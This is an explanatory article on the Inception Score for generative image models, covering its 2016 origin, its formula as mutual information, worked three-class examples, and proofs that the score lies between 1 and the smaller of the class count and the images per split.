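# The Inception Score for generative image models: definition, upper bounds and failure modes

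## Why image generators needed a score and how this one was introduced

The Inception Score (IS) is a number that rates how well a computer program generates images. To compute it, a researcher generates a large batch of images with the program, usually 50,000, runs each one through a neural network that recognises 1,000 kinds of object, and combines the network's outputs into a single number. A higher score should mean that the images are more recognisable and more varied. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) introduced the score in one short section, but most of the paper is about how to train GANs, a kind of image generator that is difficult to train.

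A generator is any model that produces images. Salimans and colleagues worked on one kind, the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two neural networks train against each other. One turns a list of random numbers into an image. The other, the discriminator, receives real and generated images and learns to tell them apart, while the first learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real. When training goes well, new random numbers produce new images that resemble the training photographs. A common failure is collapse, where the generator produces nearly the same image whatever numbers go in.

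### Likelihood and its limits

Researchers traditionally compared generative models by likelihood. They held some real images out of training, then measured the probability each model assigned to those images, usually as a logarithm. By this measure, a model that assigns higher probability to unseen real images has captured more of what real images are like.

A GAN generates images but doesn't give the probability of any particular one. Calculating that probability would require finding which random inputs produce the image and how likely those inputs are, which nobody can do in practice for a large network. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, call such models black boxes, meaning that anyone can draw as many samples as they like but can assume nothing else about the model. Some older models pose a similar problem because they have a likelihood in principle, but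 evaluating it requires an intractable sum or integral.

The Parzen window estimate was a workaround. It places a small Gaussian bump of probability on each image in a generated set, adds the bumps up, and computes how probable the held-out real images are under the result. Denton, Chintala and colleagues (2015) used a version of this for their own GAN in *Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks*, but conceded that the method performs poorly in high dimensions. Images are very high-dimensional because they have a dimension for every pixel and colour.

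Parzen estimates should not be used to choose between models, because they can score a crude model above the true distribution. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) compared Parzen estimates for several models of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A GAN scored 225 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Samples from the true distribution, the best any generator could produce, scored 243. A simple model built with k-means clustering scored 313, 70 nats higher than the true distribution.

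Even an exact likelihood would not show which generator makes better pictures, so sample quality has to be judged from the samples themselves. Theis and colleagues consider a mixture that uses an excellent model 1% of the time and outputs white noise the other 99%. The mixture still gives any real image at least one hundredth of the probability that the excellent model gave it, so the log-likelihood falls by at most $\ln 100 \approx 4.61$ nats. This is a small drop, since the differences between models on 32×32-pixel images can run into the thousands of nats. Conversely, a lookup table of stored training images produces flawless pictures but has a poor likelihood on unseen ones.

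### Class probabilities, entropy and divergence

The Inception Score evaluates generated images with a classifier, a network that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes. The standard choice is Inception v3, trained on ImageNet's roughly 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of these classes are specific, such as fox squirrel, moving van and milk can.

A classifier produces a raw number for every class. The softmax function raises $e$ to each number and divides the results by their sum, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. For example, if a classifier with three classes gives an image 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

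Two quantities from information theory do the rest of the work. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

For the cat-dog-truck example it comes to 0.83. It would be 0 if cat had all the probability, and $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ if the three classes shared it equally. With 1,000 classes the maximum is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.91$.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities, $p$, is from another, $q$:

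$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

It is 0 when the two are identical and positive otherwise. From the cat-dog-truck probabilities to an even three-way split it is 0.27. (Order matters: from the even split to the cat-dog-truck probabilities it is 0.31.)

### From paid raters to an automatic score

Because likelihood was unavailable, the obvious alternative was to ask people. Salimans and colleagues, who credit the idea to Denton and colleagues, used a web page to show images to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and asked them to pick out the computer-generated ones. The generator passed if the workers did no better than chance. For handwritten digits, the workers were right in 52.4% of 2,000 votes, so the generator more or less passed.

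The harder test used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images, each 32×32 pixels, in ten categories such as airplane, frog and truck. Half the images shown were real and half came from the best GAN in the paper. Workers correctly identified 78.7% of them as real or generated. The researchers themselves got more than 95% right.

That gap illustrates why the researchers wanted another measure. The same generator had a human error rate of 21.3% or under 5%, depending on who judged its images, and the researchers suspected that the workers either did not know CIFAR-10 well enough or did not care enough. They report that results varied with the task setup and the raters' motivation, and that feedback had an even larger effect. When the web page showed workers which images they had got wrong, they learned to recognize the flaws and judged the images much more harshly. A second laboratory using a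 slightly different web page could not have compared its results with these.

So Salimans and colleagues proposed an automatic substitute with two requirements. First, the classifier should put most of the probability for each image on one class or a few, because an image that contains a meaningful object, unlike a grey smudge, ought to be easy to classify. Second, the predictions should vary across the set, so that their average spreads over many classes. A generator that draws one perfect airplane over and over meets the first requirement but not the second. Each image's probabilities should therefore have low entropy, and their average over all images should have high entropy. The KL divergence between each image's probabilities and that average captures both requirements. Because the score partly measures variety, the researchers advised computing it on a large sample and suggested 50,000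 images.

The paper offers a guess about why a classifier's confidence should be related to what people find realistic. Its GANs produced images that raters liked better when the discriminator also had to learn the class labels of the training images. The researchers suggest that human vision is strongly tuned to cues that reveal what kind of object is in view, and presumably less sensitive to local detail that does not help with this. A score that measures what they call "objectness" would then capture much of what people respond to. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers left testing it to later work.

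### The evidence for the score in 2016

The paper supports the score with two pieces of evidence, both from CIFAR-10. In the first, the researchers kept only the top 1% of generated images as ranked by the score and repeated the sorting task with Mechanical Turk workers. Accuracy fell from 78.7% to 71.4%, as it should if the score favors realistic images. The effect may be larger than it looks. If the second test was also half real images, and workers did equally well on those, their accuracy on the generated half fell by about 15 percentage points. But 71.4% is still well above chance, even for the top-scoring 1% of images, and the paper does not give the number of votes behind either figure. The test also bears almost entirely on the first requirement, because a worker judging whether one picture looks real learns very little about whether thousands of others look different from it.

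The second piece of evidence is a comparison of generators. Salimans and colleagues trained their GAN with most of the paper's techniques, then ran ablations, removing or replacing one ingredient at a time. They scored 50,000 images from each version. The table gives their reported scores with standard deviations.

| Images | Inception Score | What changed in training |
|---|---|---|
| Real CIFAR-10 images | 11.24 ± 0.12 | (no generator) |
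| Full method | 8.09 ± 0.07 | nothing removed |
| Ordinary batch normalisation | 7.54 ± 0.07 | replaces a variant that rescales each example against a fixed reference batch |
| No labels, with historical averaging | 6.86 ± 0.06 | removes class labels; adds a penalty on weights that stray from their past average |
| No label smoothing | 6.83 ± 0.06 | discriminator trains on a hard target of 1 for real images, instead of a softer one such as 0.9 |
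| No labels | 4.36 ± 0.04 | removes class labels and adds nothing |
| No minibatch features | 3.87 ± 0.03 | discriminator can no longer compare the images in a batch with each other |

The order makes sense, with real images first and the version without minibatch features last. Those features are meant to prevent collapse by letting the discriminator compare images within a batch and detect that they are all alike. The researchers add that every model that collapsed even partially got a relatively low score. This is the better evidence for the second requirement, because the workers' test could hardly have detected such a lack of variety.

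This evidence only weakly validates the score, though. The paper states that the score "highly correlates with human judgment" but gives no correlation coefficient. Readers can't calculate one, because the published rater results cover only the best CIFAR-10 generator. For the ablated versions, the human judgment is the researchers' own opinion of the sample images, which they print so that readers can judge for themselves. All the evidence comes from one dataset of tiny images and one family of models, GANs that share most of their design.

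Scores in the 2016 ablations range widely, from 8.09 down to 3.87, and nearly any sensible measure would separate a working GAN from a collapsed one. Later papers used the score to make much finer distinctions. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) listed 8.09 as a baseline in a table of CIFAR-10 results, alongside other methods that scored 8.25 and 8.59. The 2016 experiments don't show that people would notice a difference as small as the 0.16 between 8.09 and 8.25.

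Salimans and colleagues were more careful about the Inception Score than many who later used it. They called it a rough guide, suitable only for evaluating models trained on some independent criterion, and warned that optimising it directly would produce images that fool the classifier.

### Adoption and present use

The score still spread quickly. In 2018 Barratt and Sharma called it the most widely used metric for image generators. They criticized it throughout their paper but did not dispute that it agrees with human judgment over a significant part of its range of use. *Text to Image Generation and Editing*, a 2025 survey, still cites the 2016 finding and introduces the score as one that agrees well with human evaluation.

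In 2026, papers on ImageNet generation routinely report the Inception Score, usually beside the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far generated images are from real ones, with lower values better. *Scale as a Modality* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) is typical. "Following standard practice", it reports both numbers and three others in a table of about twenty models, whose Inception Scores run from 182.0 to 310.6. These values are not comparable with the 8.09 for CIFAR-10, because an ImageNet generator is expected to cover all 1,000 of the classifier's classes. The paper's largest model has an FID of 1.43 and an Inception Score of 304.6, while a smaller one has a slightly worse FID (1.50) but a slightly better Inception Score (308.7). The abstract gives the FID rather than the Inception Score. For images generated from written prompts, the paper replaces both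 measures with two benchmarks that test whether the picture matches the prompt.

Researchers seem to keep the score mainly for continuity. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports FID and the Inception Score "to facilitate comparison with prior work", and proposes its own measure for judging quality. Reporting the score also takes no extra work, since the evaluation code described in *No Channels Left Behind* (2026) outputs it in the same run as FID. Some researchers now leave it out anyway. *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* (2026), another ImageNet paper from November, reports FID, averages of similar distances computed with several newer networks, and precision and recall.

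## How the score is computed from classifier outputs

The Inception Score of a generator is

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is an image from the generator and $y$ is a class. The conditional class distribution, $p(y|x)$, is the list of probabilities the classifier gives for that image. The marginal class distribution, $p(y)$, is the average of those lists over all the generator's images, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ means an average over images. The score is the exponential of the average KL divergence between each image's class probabilities and the marginal distribution.

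A generator can produce images without end, so in practice researchers estimate both averages from a finite sample. With $N$ images and a classifier that has $K$ classes, they do the following:

1. Generate the $N$ images, usually 50,000.
2. Resize each one to 299×299 pixels and rescale its colour values to the range Inception v3 accepts.
3. Run each image through the classifier, which gives $K$ probabilities.
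4. Average the $N$ lists of probabilities, class by class, to get $p(y)$.
5. Compute the KL divergence of each image's list from that average.
6. Average the $N$ divergences.
7. Raise $e$ to the result.

Resizing matters because it produces most of the pixels the classifier receives. The software library torch-fidelity, which reproduces the original computation, enlarges CIFAR-10 images from 32×32 to 299×299, so the classifier receives about 87 pixels for every one the generator made. The extra pixels are weighted averages of nearby pixels in the original image.

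NVIDIA's published code, which aims to match the 2016 implementation, does steps 4 to 7 in three lines of Python. It runs those lines on each of several equal groups of images, called splits (usually ten), and reports the mean and standard deviation of the groups' scores. The standard deviation is the number after the "±" in published results.

The KL divergence in step 5 is always finite. It would be infinite only if the classifier assigned an image some probability for a class that has zero probability in the reference distribution. That can't happen here, because the reference distribution is an average that includes the classifier's output for that image.

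### The score as a difference between two entropies

The formula contains one divergence, but Salimans and colleagues described two requirements: confident predictions for each image and varied predictions across the set. A short derivation connects them. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2017), in *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets*, and Gallo Fernández (2025), in *Poolformer*, both give versions of it. Writing $k$ for a particular class:

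$$
\begin{aligned}
\ln \mathrm{IS} &= \mathbb{E}_x \sum_k p(k|x) \ln \frac{p(k|x)}{p(k)} \\
&= \mathbb{E}_x \sum_k p(k|x) \ln p(k|x) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_x \sum_k p(k|x) \ln p(k) \\
&= -\,\mathbb{E}_x\, H\big(p(y|x)\big) \;-\; \sum_k \mathbb{E}_x\big[p(k|x)\big] \ln p(k) \\
&= -\,H(y|x) \;-\; \sum_k p(k) \ln p(k) \\
&= H(y) - H(y|x)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the definition of KL divergence, and the second splits the logarithm of a ratio into a difference. The third line writes the left-hand sum as a negative entropy. On the right, $\ln p(k)$ is the same for every image, so only $p(k|x)$ needs averaging. That average is $p(k)$ by definition, which gives the fourth line. The remaining term on the right is the entropy of the marginal distribution.

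$H(y|x)$ is the average entropy of the individual images' predictions, and $H(y)$ is the entropy of the averaged prediction, so each requirement has its own term. The score increases when $H(y)$ rises or $H(y|x)$ falls. The two terms have equal weight, which follows from the use of the KL divergence.

The difference $H(y) - H(y|x)$ is also the mutual information between an image and its predicted label, written $I(x;y)$. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of two quantities and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Barratt and Sharma prove the identity by using $p(x,k) = p(x)\,p(k|x)$:

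$$
\begin{aligned}
I(x;y) &= \sum_x \sum_k p(x,k) \ln \frac{p(x,k)}{p(x)\,p(k)} \\
&= \sum_x p(x) \sum_k p(k|x) \ln \frac{p(k|x)}{p(k)} = \ln \mathrm{IS}
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose someone picks a generated image at random and draws a label for it using the classifier's probabilities, so the label won't always be the classifier's top choice. Before you see the image, your uncertainty about the label is $H(y)$. After you see the image and the classifier's probabilities for it, your uncertainty is $H(y|x)$ on average. The logarithm of the Inception Score is the reduction in uncertainty, $H(y) - H(y|x)$.

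The entropy $H(y)$ alone is a poor measure of diversity. If every image is the same grey smudge and the classifier gives all classes equal probability, the average prediction is also uniform and $H(y)$ is at its maximum. Even so, the two entropies are often treated as separate measurements. *A Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to Online Selection and Evaluation of Generative Models* (2024), for example, associates a higher $H(y)$ with diversity and a lower $H(y|x)$ with fidelity, which is a reasonable account of how each one affects the score.

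When Zhou and colleagues trained GANs on CIFAR-10, they expected $H(y)$ to increase during training as the images became more varied, but it usually decreased. One plausible reason is that the classifier makes vague predictions for poor early images, and these inflate $H(y)$ until the images improve.

### A worked example with three classes

Suppose the classifier has three classes: cat, dog and truck. A generator produces three images. The classifier gives the first image a probability of 0.9 for cat and 0.05 each for dog and truck. The second image gets 0.9 for dog and the third gets 0.9 for truck, again with 0.05 for each of the other classes.

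The average probability of each class is $(0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3 = 1/3$, so $H(y) = \ln 3 \approx 1.099$. Each image's own entropy is

$$-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.05 \ln 0.05 + 0.05 \ln 0.05) \approx 0.394$$

The difference is 0.704, so the score is $e^{0.704} \approx 2.02$. Computing the KL divergence directly gives the same answer, since each image's divergence from the average distribution is $0.9 \ln 2.7 + 0.1 \ln 0.15 \approx 0.704$.

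The table shows what happens to the score as the set of images changes.

| Images | $H(y)$ | $H(y\|x)$ | IS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sharp images, one per class | 1.099 | 0.394 | 2.02 |
| The same three, plus one with probability 1/3 for each class | 1.099 | 0.570 | 1.70 |
| Only two of the three sharp images | 0.857 | 0.394 | 1.59 |
| Three less sharp images (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), one per class | 1.099 | 0.639 | 1.58 |
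| Three identical sharp images | 0.394 | 0.394 | 1.00 |
| Three images with probability 1/3 for each class | 1.099 | 1.099 | 1.00 |

Adding an ambiguous image leaves the average prediction uniform, so $H(y)$ stays the same and the score drops from 2.02 to 1.70 only because $H(y|x)$ rises. Removing one of the sharp images leaves $H(y|x)$ unchanged, but the average prediction becomes 0.475, 0.475 and 0.05, which lowers $H(y)$ and brings the score down to 1.59.

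The two middle rows have nearly identical scores, 1.59 and 1.58, but very different faults. One generator never draws a truck, while the other draws all three classes a bit less recognisably. That difference would matter a lot to someone who wanted pictures of trucks. In the bottom two rows, a generator that repeats one perfect cat and a generator that produces only unrecognisable images both score exactly 1.

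Publishing $H(y)$ and $H(y|x)$ with the score would distinguish all of these cases and take no extra work, because both come from the same table of probabilities. The two values wouldn't be enough to fully diagnose a real generator, given the problem with $H(y)$ above, but they would be more informative than the score alone.

### What the exponential does

Salimans and colleagues justified the exponential only briefly, saying that it makes the values easier to compare. A better justification comes from ecology.

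Ecologists who want to measure the diversity of a community face a similar problem, with species in place of classes. Entropy accounts for both the number of species and how evenly individuals are spread over them, but a value in nats is hard to interpret, so ecologists usually exponentiate it. *Functional zoning of biodiversity profiles* (2023) describes the result as an equivalent number of equally abundant species, and *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) uses the same definition, $e^{H(p)}$. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) gives the example of a community of 50 species in which half of all individuals are divided equally among 45 species and the other half equally among the remaining five. The exponential of the entropy is 30, so the community is as diverse as one with 30 equally common species.

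The same reading works for the Inception Score, because the exponential of a difference is a ratio:

$$\mathrm{IS} = \frac{e^{H(y)}}{e^{H(y|x)}}$$

The numerator is the effective number of classes across the whole set. The denominator is the effective number of classes over which the classifier spreads its probability for a typical image. For the three sharp images these are 3 and about 1.48. Their ratio, $3/1.48 \approx 2.02$, is an effective number of distinguishable classes. A generator that draws $M$ classes equally often, with the classifier always completely certain, scores exactly $M$, so 2.02 is about the score such a generator would get with two classes.

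Scores are much larger on ImageNet, where the largest model in *Scale as a Modality* scored 304.6, the same as a generator with about 305 equally common and perfectly distinct classes. The model could still be drawing all 1,000 classes equally often, with the classifier dividing its probability among an effective 3.3 classes per image.

Barratt and Sharma would drop the exponential, which they say the original researchers included "only for aesthetic purposes". They propose reporting the average divergence itself:

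$$S(G) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y|x_i)\,\|\,\hat p(y)\big)$$

where $G$ is the generator, $x_i$ is the $i$-th image and $\hat p(y)$ is the average prediction over the entire sample. They give two advantages. The number has a direct meaning as mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about an image's ImageNet class. And its average doesn't depend on how anyone groups the images. With the exponential it does: if two equal groups have average divergences of 0.5 and 0.9, the average of their exponentials is 2.05, while the exponential of their average is 2.01. (Removing the exponential fixes this only if $\hat p(y)$ comes from all the images, which is why their proposal changes both.)

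The exponential is more than an aesthetic choice, as *Entropy and Diversity* illustrates with an argument adapted from the ecologist Jost. An oil company plans to destroy the wildlife on half of 16 equally sized islands that share no species. Each island has an effective four species, so the effective number falls from 64 to 32, a loss of 50%. But if "diversity" means entropy, the company's lawyers can say that $\ln 32 / \ln 64$, or 83%, of it survives, and the environmentalists' lawyers can use the same calculation on the doomed islands to say that 83% will be lost.

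Comparing logarithmic scores proportionally would be similarly misleading. If a generator that draws all 1,000 classes perfectly and equally often loses half of them, its Inception Score halves from 1,000 to 500, but the logarithm falls by only 10%, from 6.91 to 6.21.

Two generators rank in the same order whether their scores are given in nats or exponentiated, so long as each score comes from a single computation over all the images. On the exponential scale, a given gap in points corresponds to a smaller difference in nats at higher scores, so it is better to compare scores by their ratio. The gap between CIFAR-10 scores of 8.09 and 8.25 is 0.020 nats, which is larger than the 0.013 nats between ImageNet scores of 304.6 and 308.7, even though it is much smaller in points.

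### What the formula leaves out

The formula doesn't use real images, which affect the score only through the classifier's training. Gallo Fernández identifies this as a key limitation, and the one FID was designed to overcome. The score therefore favours an even spread over the classifier's classes even if the generator's training data was uneven. If 90% of the generator's training photographs were cats, a generator that reproduced that proportion would score lower than one that drew cats, dogs and trucks equally often.

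The calculation also stops using the pixels after step 3. From then on it uses only a table with one row per image and one column per class, so any two images with the same row are interchangeable. Gallo Fernández warns that artifacts in low-level detail may therefore go unnoticed. Some detail is lost before the classifier processes the image, since shrinking a 512×512 image to 299×299 removes about two thirds of its pixels. The formula isn't specific to images, and Gallo Fernández applies it to one-second recordings of spoken digits, using a classifier with ten classes.

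Similarity between classes, the columns of the table, doesn't affect the score either. *Entropy and Diversity* makes this criticism of the exponential of entropy in ecology, where a forest of ten equally common species of larch counts as just as diverse as a forest of ten equally common but very different species. ImageNet has many classes for individual dog breeds. A generator that produced 100 of these breeds, equally often and all confidently classified, would score 100, the same as one that produced 100 unrelated kinds of object under the same conditions.

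The last omission affects conditional generators, which draw a class on request. In the formula, $y$ is the label the classifier predicts, and the label the user asked for never appears. Benny, Galanti and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation*, prove that the score of such a generator is a product of two factors:

$$\mathrm{IS} = \mathrm{BCIS} \times \mathrm{WCIS}$$

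The between-class score (BCIS) is an Inception Score computed from the average prediction for the images requested under each label. The within-class score (WCIS) measures how much the predictions vary among images requested under the same label. A good generator should have a high BCIS and a WCIS close to 1.

In the three-class example, suppose a user requests the classes equally often. If the generator always returns the sharp image of the requested class, BCIS is 2.02 and WCIS is 1. If it returns one of the three images at random regardless of the request, the average prediction is the same for every requested class, so BCIS falls to 1 and WCIS rises to 2.02. The Inception Score is 2.02 in both cases. Benny and colleagues point out that a generator can have a very high Inception Score while representing the requested classes badly. BCIS measures only whether different requests lead to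 different predictions, so a generator that returned a dog for every cat request and a cat for every dog request would still get a BCIS of 2.02.

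## Why the score cannot exceed the number of classes or the number of images

The Inception Score is always at least 1 and never exceeds $K$, the number of classes the classifier can output, or $N$, the number of images used in one computation of the score. These limits follow from the formula alone, so they hold for any generator and any classifier. *Ten Years of Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2023), a survey, gives the usual range, from 1 to the number of classes in the classifier. The limit $N$ matters mainly for small samples, but researchers can hit it without noticing because the standard code divides the images into splits and scores each one separately.

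### The limits of 1 and K

The lower limit holds because a KL divergence is never negative, and Gallo Fernández proves it in one line from that fact. The fact itself takes one more line. For every positive number $t$, $\ln t \le t - 1$, so

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{q_k}{p_k} \;\le\; \sum_k p_k\Big(\frac{q_k}{p_k} - 1\Big) = \sum_k q_k - \sum_k p_k \;\le\; 0$$

(The sums run over the classes with $p_k > 0$. Over those classes, $p$ adds up to 1 and $q$ to at most 1.) The logarithm of the score is an average of such divergences, so it is at least 0, and the score is therefore at least $e^0 = 1$.

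The score equals 1 only if every image gets exactly the same class probabilities. If a classifier gives one image 0.9 for cat and 0.05 each for dog and truck, and gives another 0.6 for cat and 0.2 each for dog and truck, cat is the most likely class for both, but the score is 1.07.

Barratt and Sharma reach the same limit through entropies, because the average entropy of the individual predictions can't be larger than the entropy of the averaged prediction. A single prediction can still have a higher entropy than the averaged one. For example, with two sharp cats and one grey smudge that gets 1/3 for each class, the smudge's prediction has an entropy of 1.10 and the averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.80.

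The upper limit follows from writing the score as a difference of entropies:

$$\ln \mathrm{IS} = H(y) - H(y|x) \;\le\; H(y) \;\le\; \ln K$$

The first inequality holds because entropy is never negative: each term $-p_k \ln p_k$ is zero or positive when $p_k$ is between 0 and 1. The second holds because an even spread has the highest entropy of any distribution over $K$ classes. To check this, let $u$ be the even distribution, which gives every class $1/K$, and compute the divergence of the average prediction from it:

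$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y)\,\|\,u\big) = \sum_k p(k) \ln \big(K\,p(k)\big) = \ln K - H(y)$$

A divergence can't be negative, so $H(y)$ can't exceed $\ln K$. Barratt and Sharma publish the chain of inequalities, as does Gallo Fernández, and both use the maximum entropy without proving it.

The score equals $K$ only when both inequalities are equalities, which means that the classifier gives all its probability to a single class for every image and the average prediction gives every class exactly $1/K$. Softmax gives every class a nonzero probability, so a real classifier can bring the score close to $K$ but can reach it only through numerical rounding.

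Rearranging the same equations gives an exact account of where the missing points went:

$$\mathrm{IS} = \frac{K}{e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(y)\,\|\,u)} \times e^{H(y|x)}}$$

Both factors in the denominator are at least 1. The first lowers the score when the images cover the classes unevenly, and the second lowers it when individual images are ambiguous.

### What an uneven spread of classes costs

The middle of the chain above contains a tighter limit than $K$:

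$$\mathrm{IS} \le e^{H(y)}$$

The right-hand side is the effective number of classes across the whole set of images. If a generator favours some classes, sharper images can't raise its score above this limit, because the limit already assumes the classifier is certain about every image. The table shows the limit for several ways of distributing images over 1,000 classes.

| Distribution of images over 1,000 classes | Highest possible score |
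|---|---|
| Even | 1,000 |
| 500 classes twice as common as the other 500 | 945 |
| Even over 900 classes, none in the other 100 | 900 |
| 500 classes three times as common as the other 500 | 877 |
| Half the images in 100 classes, half in the other 900 | 600 |
| Half the images in one class, half in the other 999 | 63 |

Moderately uneven class frequencies lower the maximum score only slightly. Making half the classes twice as common as the rest reduces it by 5.5%, less than dropping 100 classes entirely would. The reduction becomes severe when a few classes dominate. In the last row, the generator still draws all 1,000 classes, but its maximum score is 63.

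The limit applies even when the uneven class distribution matches the training data. Barratt and Sharma note that ImageNet's class distribution is skewed, and advise researchers to train on a subset with equal class sizes or account for the skew when calculating the score. This is sound advice, but judging by the table, a skew of two to one or less would explain only a small part of the gap between a typical score and 1,000.

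The inequality also means that a high score guarantees some variety in the classifier's predictions. The largest model in *Scale as a Modality* scored 304.6, so the effective number of classes across its images must be at least 304.6. It could not have reached that score by generating images of only 200 classes, however good those images were.

### The limit set by the number of images

The proof that the score can't exceed $N$ needs only the definition of the average prediction, and is derived here directly from the formula. The average includes the image's own prediction with weight $1/N$, and the other images can only add to it. So for every image $x_i$ and every class $k$,

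$$\hat p(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(k|x_j) \;\ge\; \frac{p(k|x_i)}{N}$$

The ratio $p(k|x_i)/\hat p(k)$ is therefore at most $N$. Putting this into the KL divergence gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y|x_i)\,\|\,\hat p(y)\big) = \sum_k p(k|x_i) \ln \frac{p(k|x_i)}{\hat p(k)} \;\le\; \sum_k p(k|x_i) \ln N = \ln N$$

Each image's divergence is at most $\ln N$, so the average is also at most $\ln N$, and the score is at most $e^{\ln N} = N$.

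The limit of $N$ for a set of $N$ images is easier to see using mutual information. The logarithm of the score is the average amount of information that a label drawn from the classifier's probabilities gives about which image it belongs to. Identifying the image exactly takes $\ln N$ of information, so the logarithm can't exceed $\ln N$ and the score can't exceed $N$.

The score equals $N$, the number of images, when each class has nonzero probability for at most one image. This doesn't require confident predictions. Suppose there are four classes and two images, and the classifier assigns probability 1/2 to each of classes 1 and 2 for the first image, and 1/2 to each of classes 3 and 4 for the second. The score is 2, the maximum for two images.

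If a generator can draw only 50 different pictures, its score is at most 50, even if the researcher samples 50,000 images. The proof is nearly the same. If a picture makes up a share $w$ of the sample, the average prediction for each class is at least $w$ times the classifier's prediction for that picture, so the picture's divergence from the average is at most $\ln(1/w)$. The average divergence over the sample is therefore at most the entropy of the shares, which for 50 pictures is at most $\ln 50$.

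A published counterpart of this limit exists in work on estimating mutual information. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, analyse estimates that compare each sample in a batch with the average over the batch. One expression in their appendix is the logarithm of the Inception Score under another name, if the classifier supplies the conditional probabilities. They state that a closely related estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, and credit the observation to van den Oord, Li and Vinyals. (Their $K$ is the batch size, which is $N$ here.)

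In their experiments, the true value approaches such a limit as they raise the correlation between pairs of 20-dimensional Gaussian variables, whose mutual information has an exact formula. Like the Inception Score, the estimate shown here uses the known conditional probabilities, but it draws one outcome $y$ for each $x$ instead of summing over all outcomes.

| True mutual information (nats) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
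|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate using the batch average | 1.9 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Estimate using a separately learned average | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |

The batch estimate is nearly right at 2 nats and less than half the true value at 10. On the exponential scale of the Inception Score, the estimate in the last column is about 120, while the true value is about 22,000. The bottom row is accurate because the researchers trained a separate model of the average instead of taking it from the batch. The limit therefore comes from using the same few samples both as the things to measure and as the standard to measure them against.

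A more general result makes it unlikely that a better formula could avoid the problem using samples alone. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that any lower bound on mutual information that is computed from $N$ samples and holds with high confidence for every distribution can't be larger than roughly a multiple of $\ln N$. The Inception Score is an easier case because the classifier gives the full list of probabilities for each image and $K$ is finite, so a large enough sample solves the problem.

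Combining the two upper limits gives

$$\mathrm{IS} \le \min(K, N)$$

The standard code computes a separate average prediction for each split, so $N$ is the number of images in a split, not the total. The limit applies to each split's score and therefore to the mean of those scores. The highest possible scores for a 1,000-class classifier are as follows.

| Images per split | Highest possible score | What sets the limit |
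|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | number of images |
| 10 | 10 | number of images |
| 100 | 100 | number of images |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | both |
| 1,500 | about 945 | images don't divide evenly among the classes |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | number of classes |

The 1,500-image case needs its own argument, also derived here, because $\min(K, N)$ is 1,000 and the true maximum is lower. The average divergence is a convex function of the predictions, and a convex function of probabilities reaches its maximum at the extremes. So the best possible set has only certain predictions, and every class receives a whole number of images. The most even way to distribute 1,500 images over 1,000 classes is to give two images to 500 classes and one image to the other 500. Two thirds of the images are then in classes with a share of 1/750, and one third are in classes with a share of 1/1,500:

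$$\exp\Big(\tfrac{2}{3}\ln 750 + \tfrac{1}{3}\ln 1500\Big) \approx 945$$

This is the same two-to-one imbalance as in the previous table, and it gives the same result. As the sample grows past 1,000 images, the maximum falls to about 942 at around 1,386 images, then rises back to 1,000 at 2,000 images. Later dips are much shallower. With 5,000 images, every class can have exactly five, so the maximum is again 1,000.

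The usual 50,000 images in ten splits give 5,000 per split, so $K$ sets the limit. If a researcher generates only 1,000 images but keeps the ten splits, each split has 100 images, and the reported score can't exceed 100 even for a model that would score 300 under the standard procedure. Computing the average prediction over the whole sample, as Barratt and Sharma propose, would raise the limit to 1,000.

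Chong and Forsyth (2020) point out in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* that the score's expected value still depends on the sample size, so having enough images that their number no longer caps the score doesn't make it accurate.

### Which number of classes counts

$K$ is the number of classes the classifier can output, whatever the number of categories in the dataset. Benny and colleagues instead use $K$ for the number of classes in the real data and write that "for a domain with K classes" the score lies between 1 and $K$. That is correct if the classifier has the same classes as the data, but not for the most common early use of the score, in which researchers used Inception v3, with its 1,000 ImageNet classes, to score images from the ten categories of CIFAR-10. Salimans and colleagues reported a score of 11.24 for real CIFAR-10 images, which exceeds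 10.

Images from CIFAR-10's ten categories can score above 10 because the classifier makes distinctions within those categories. It has separate classes for many breeds of dog, so photographs from the single dog category can get quite different predictions.

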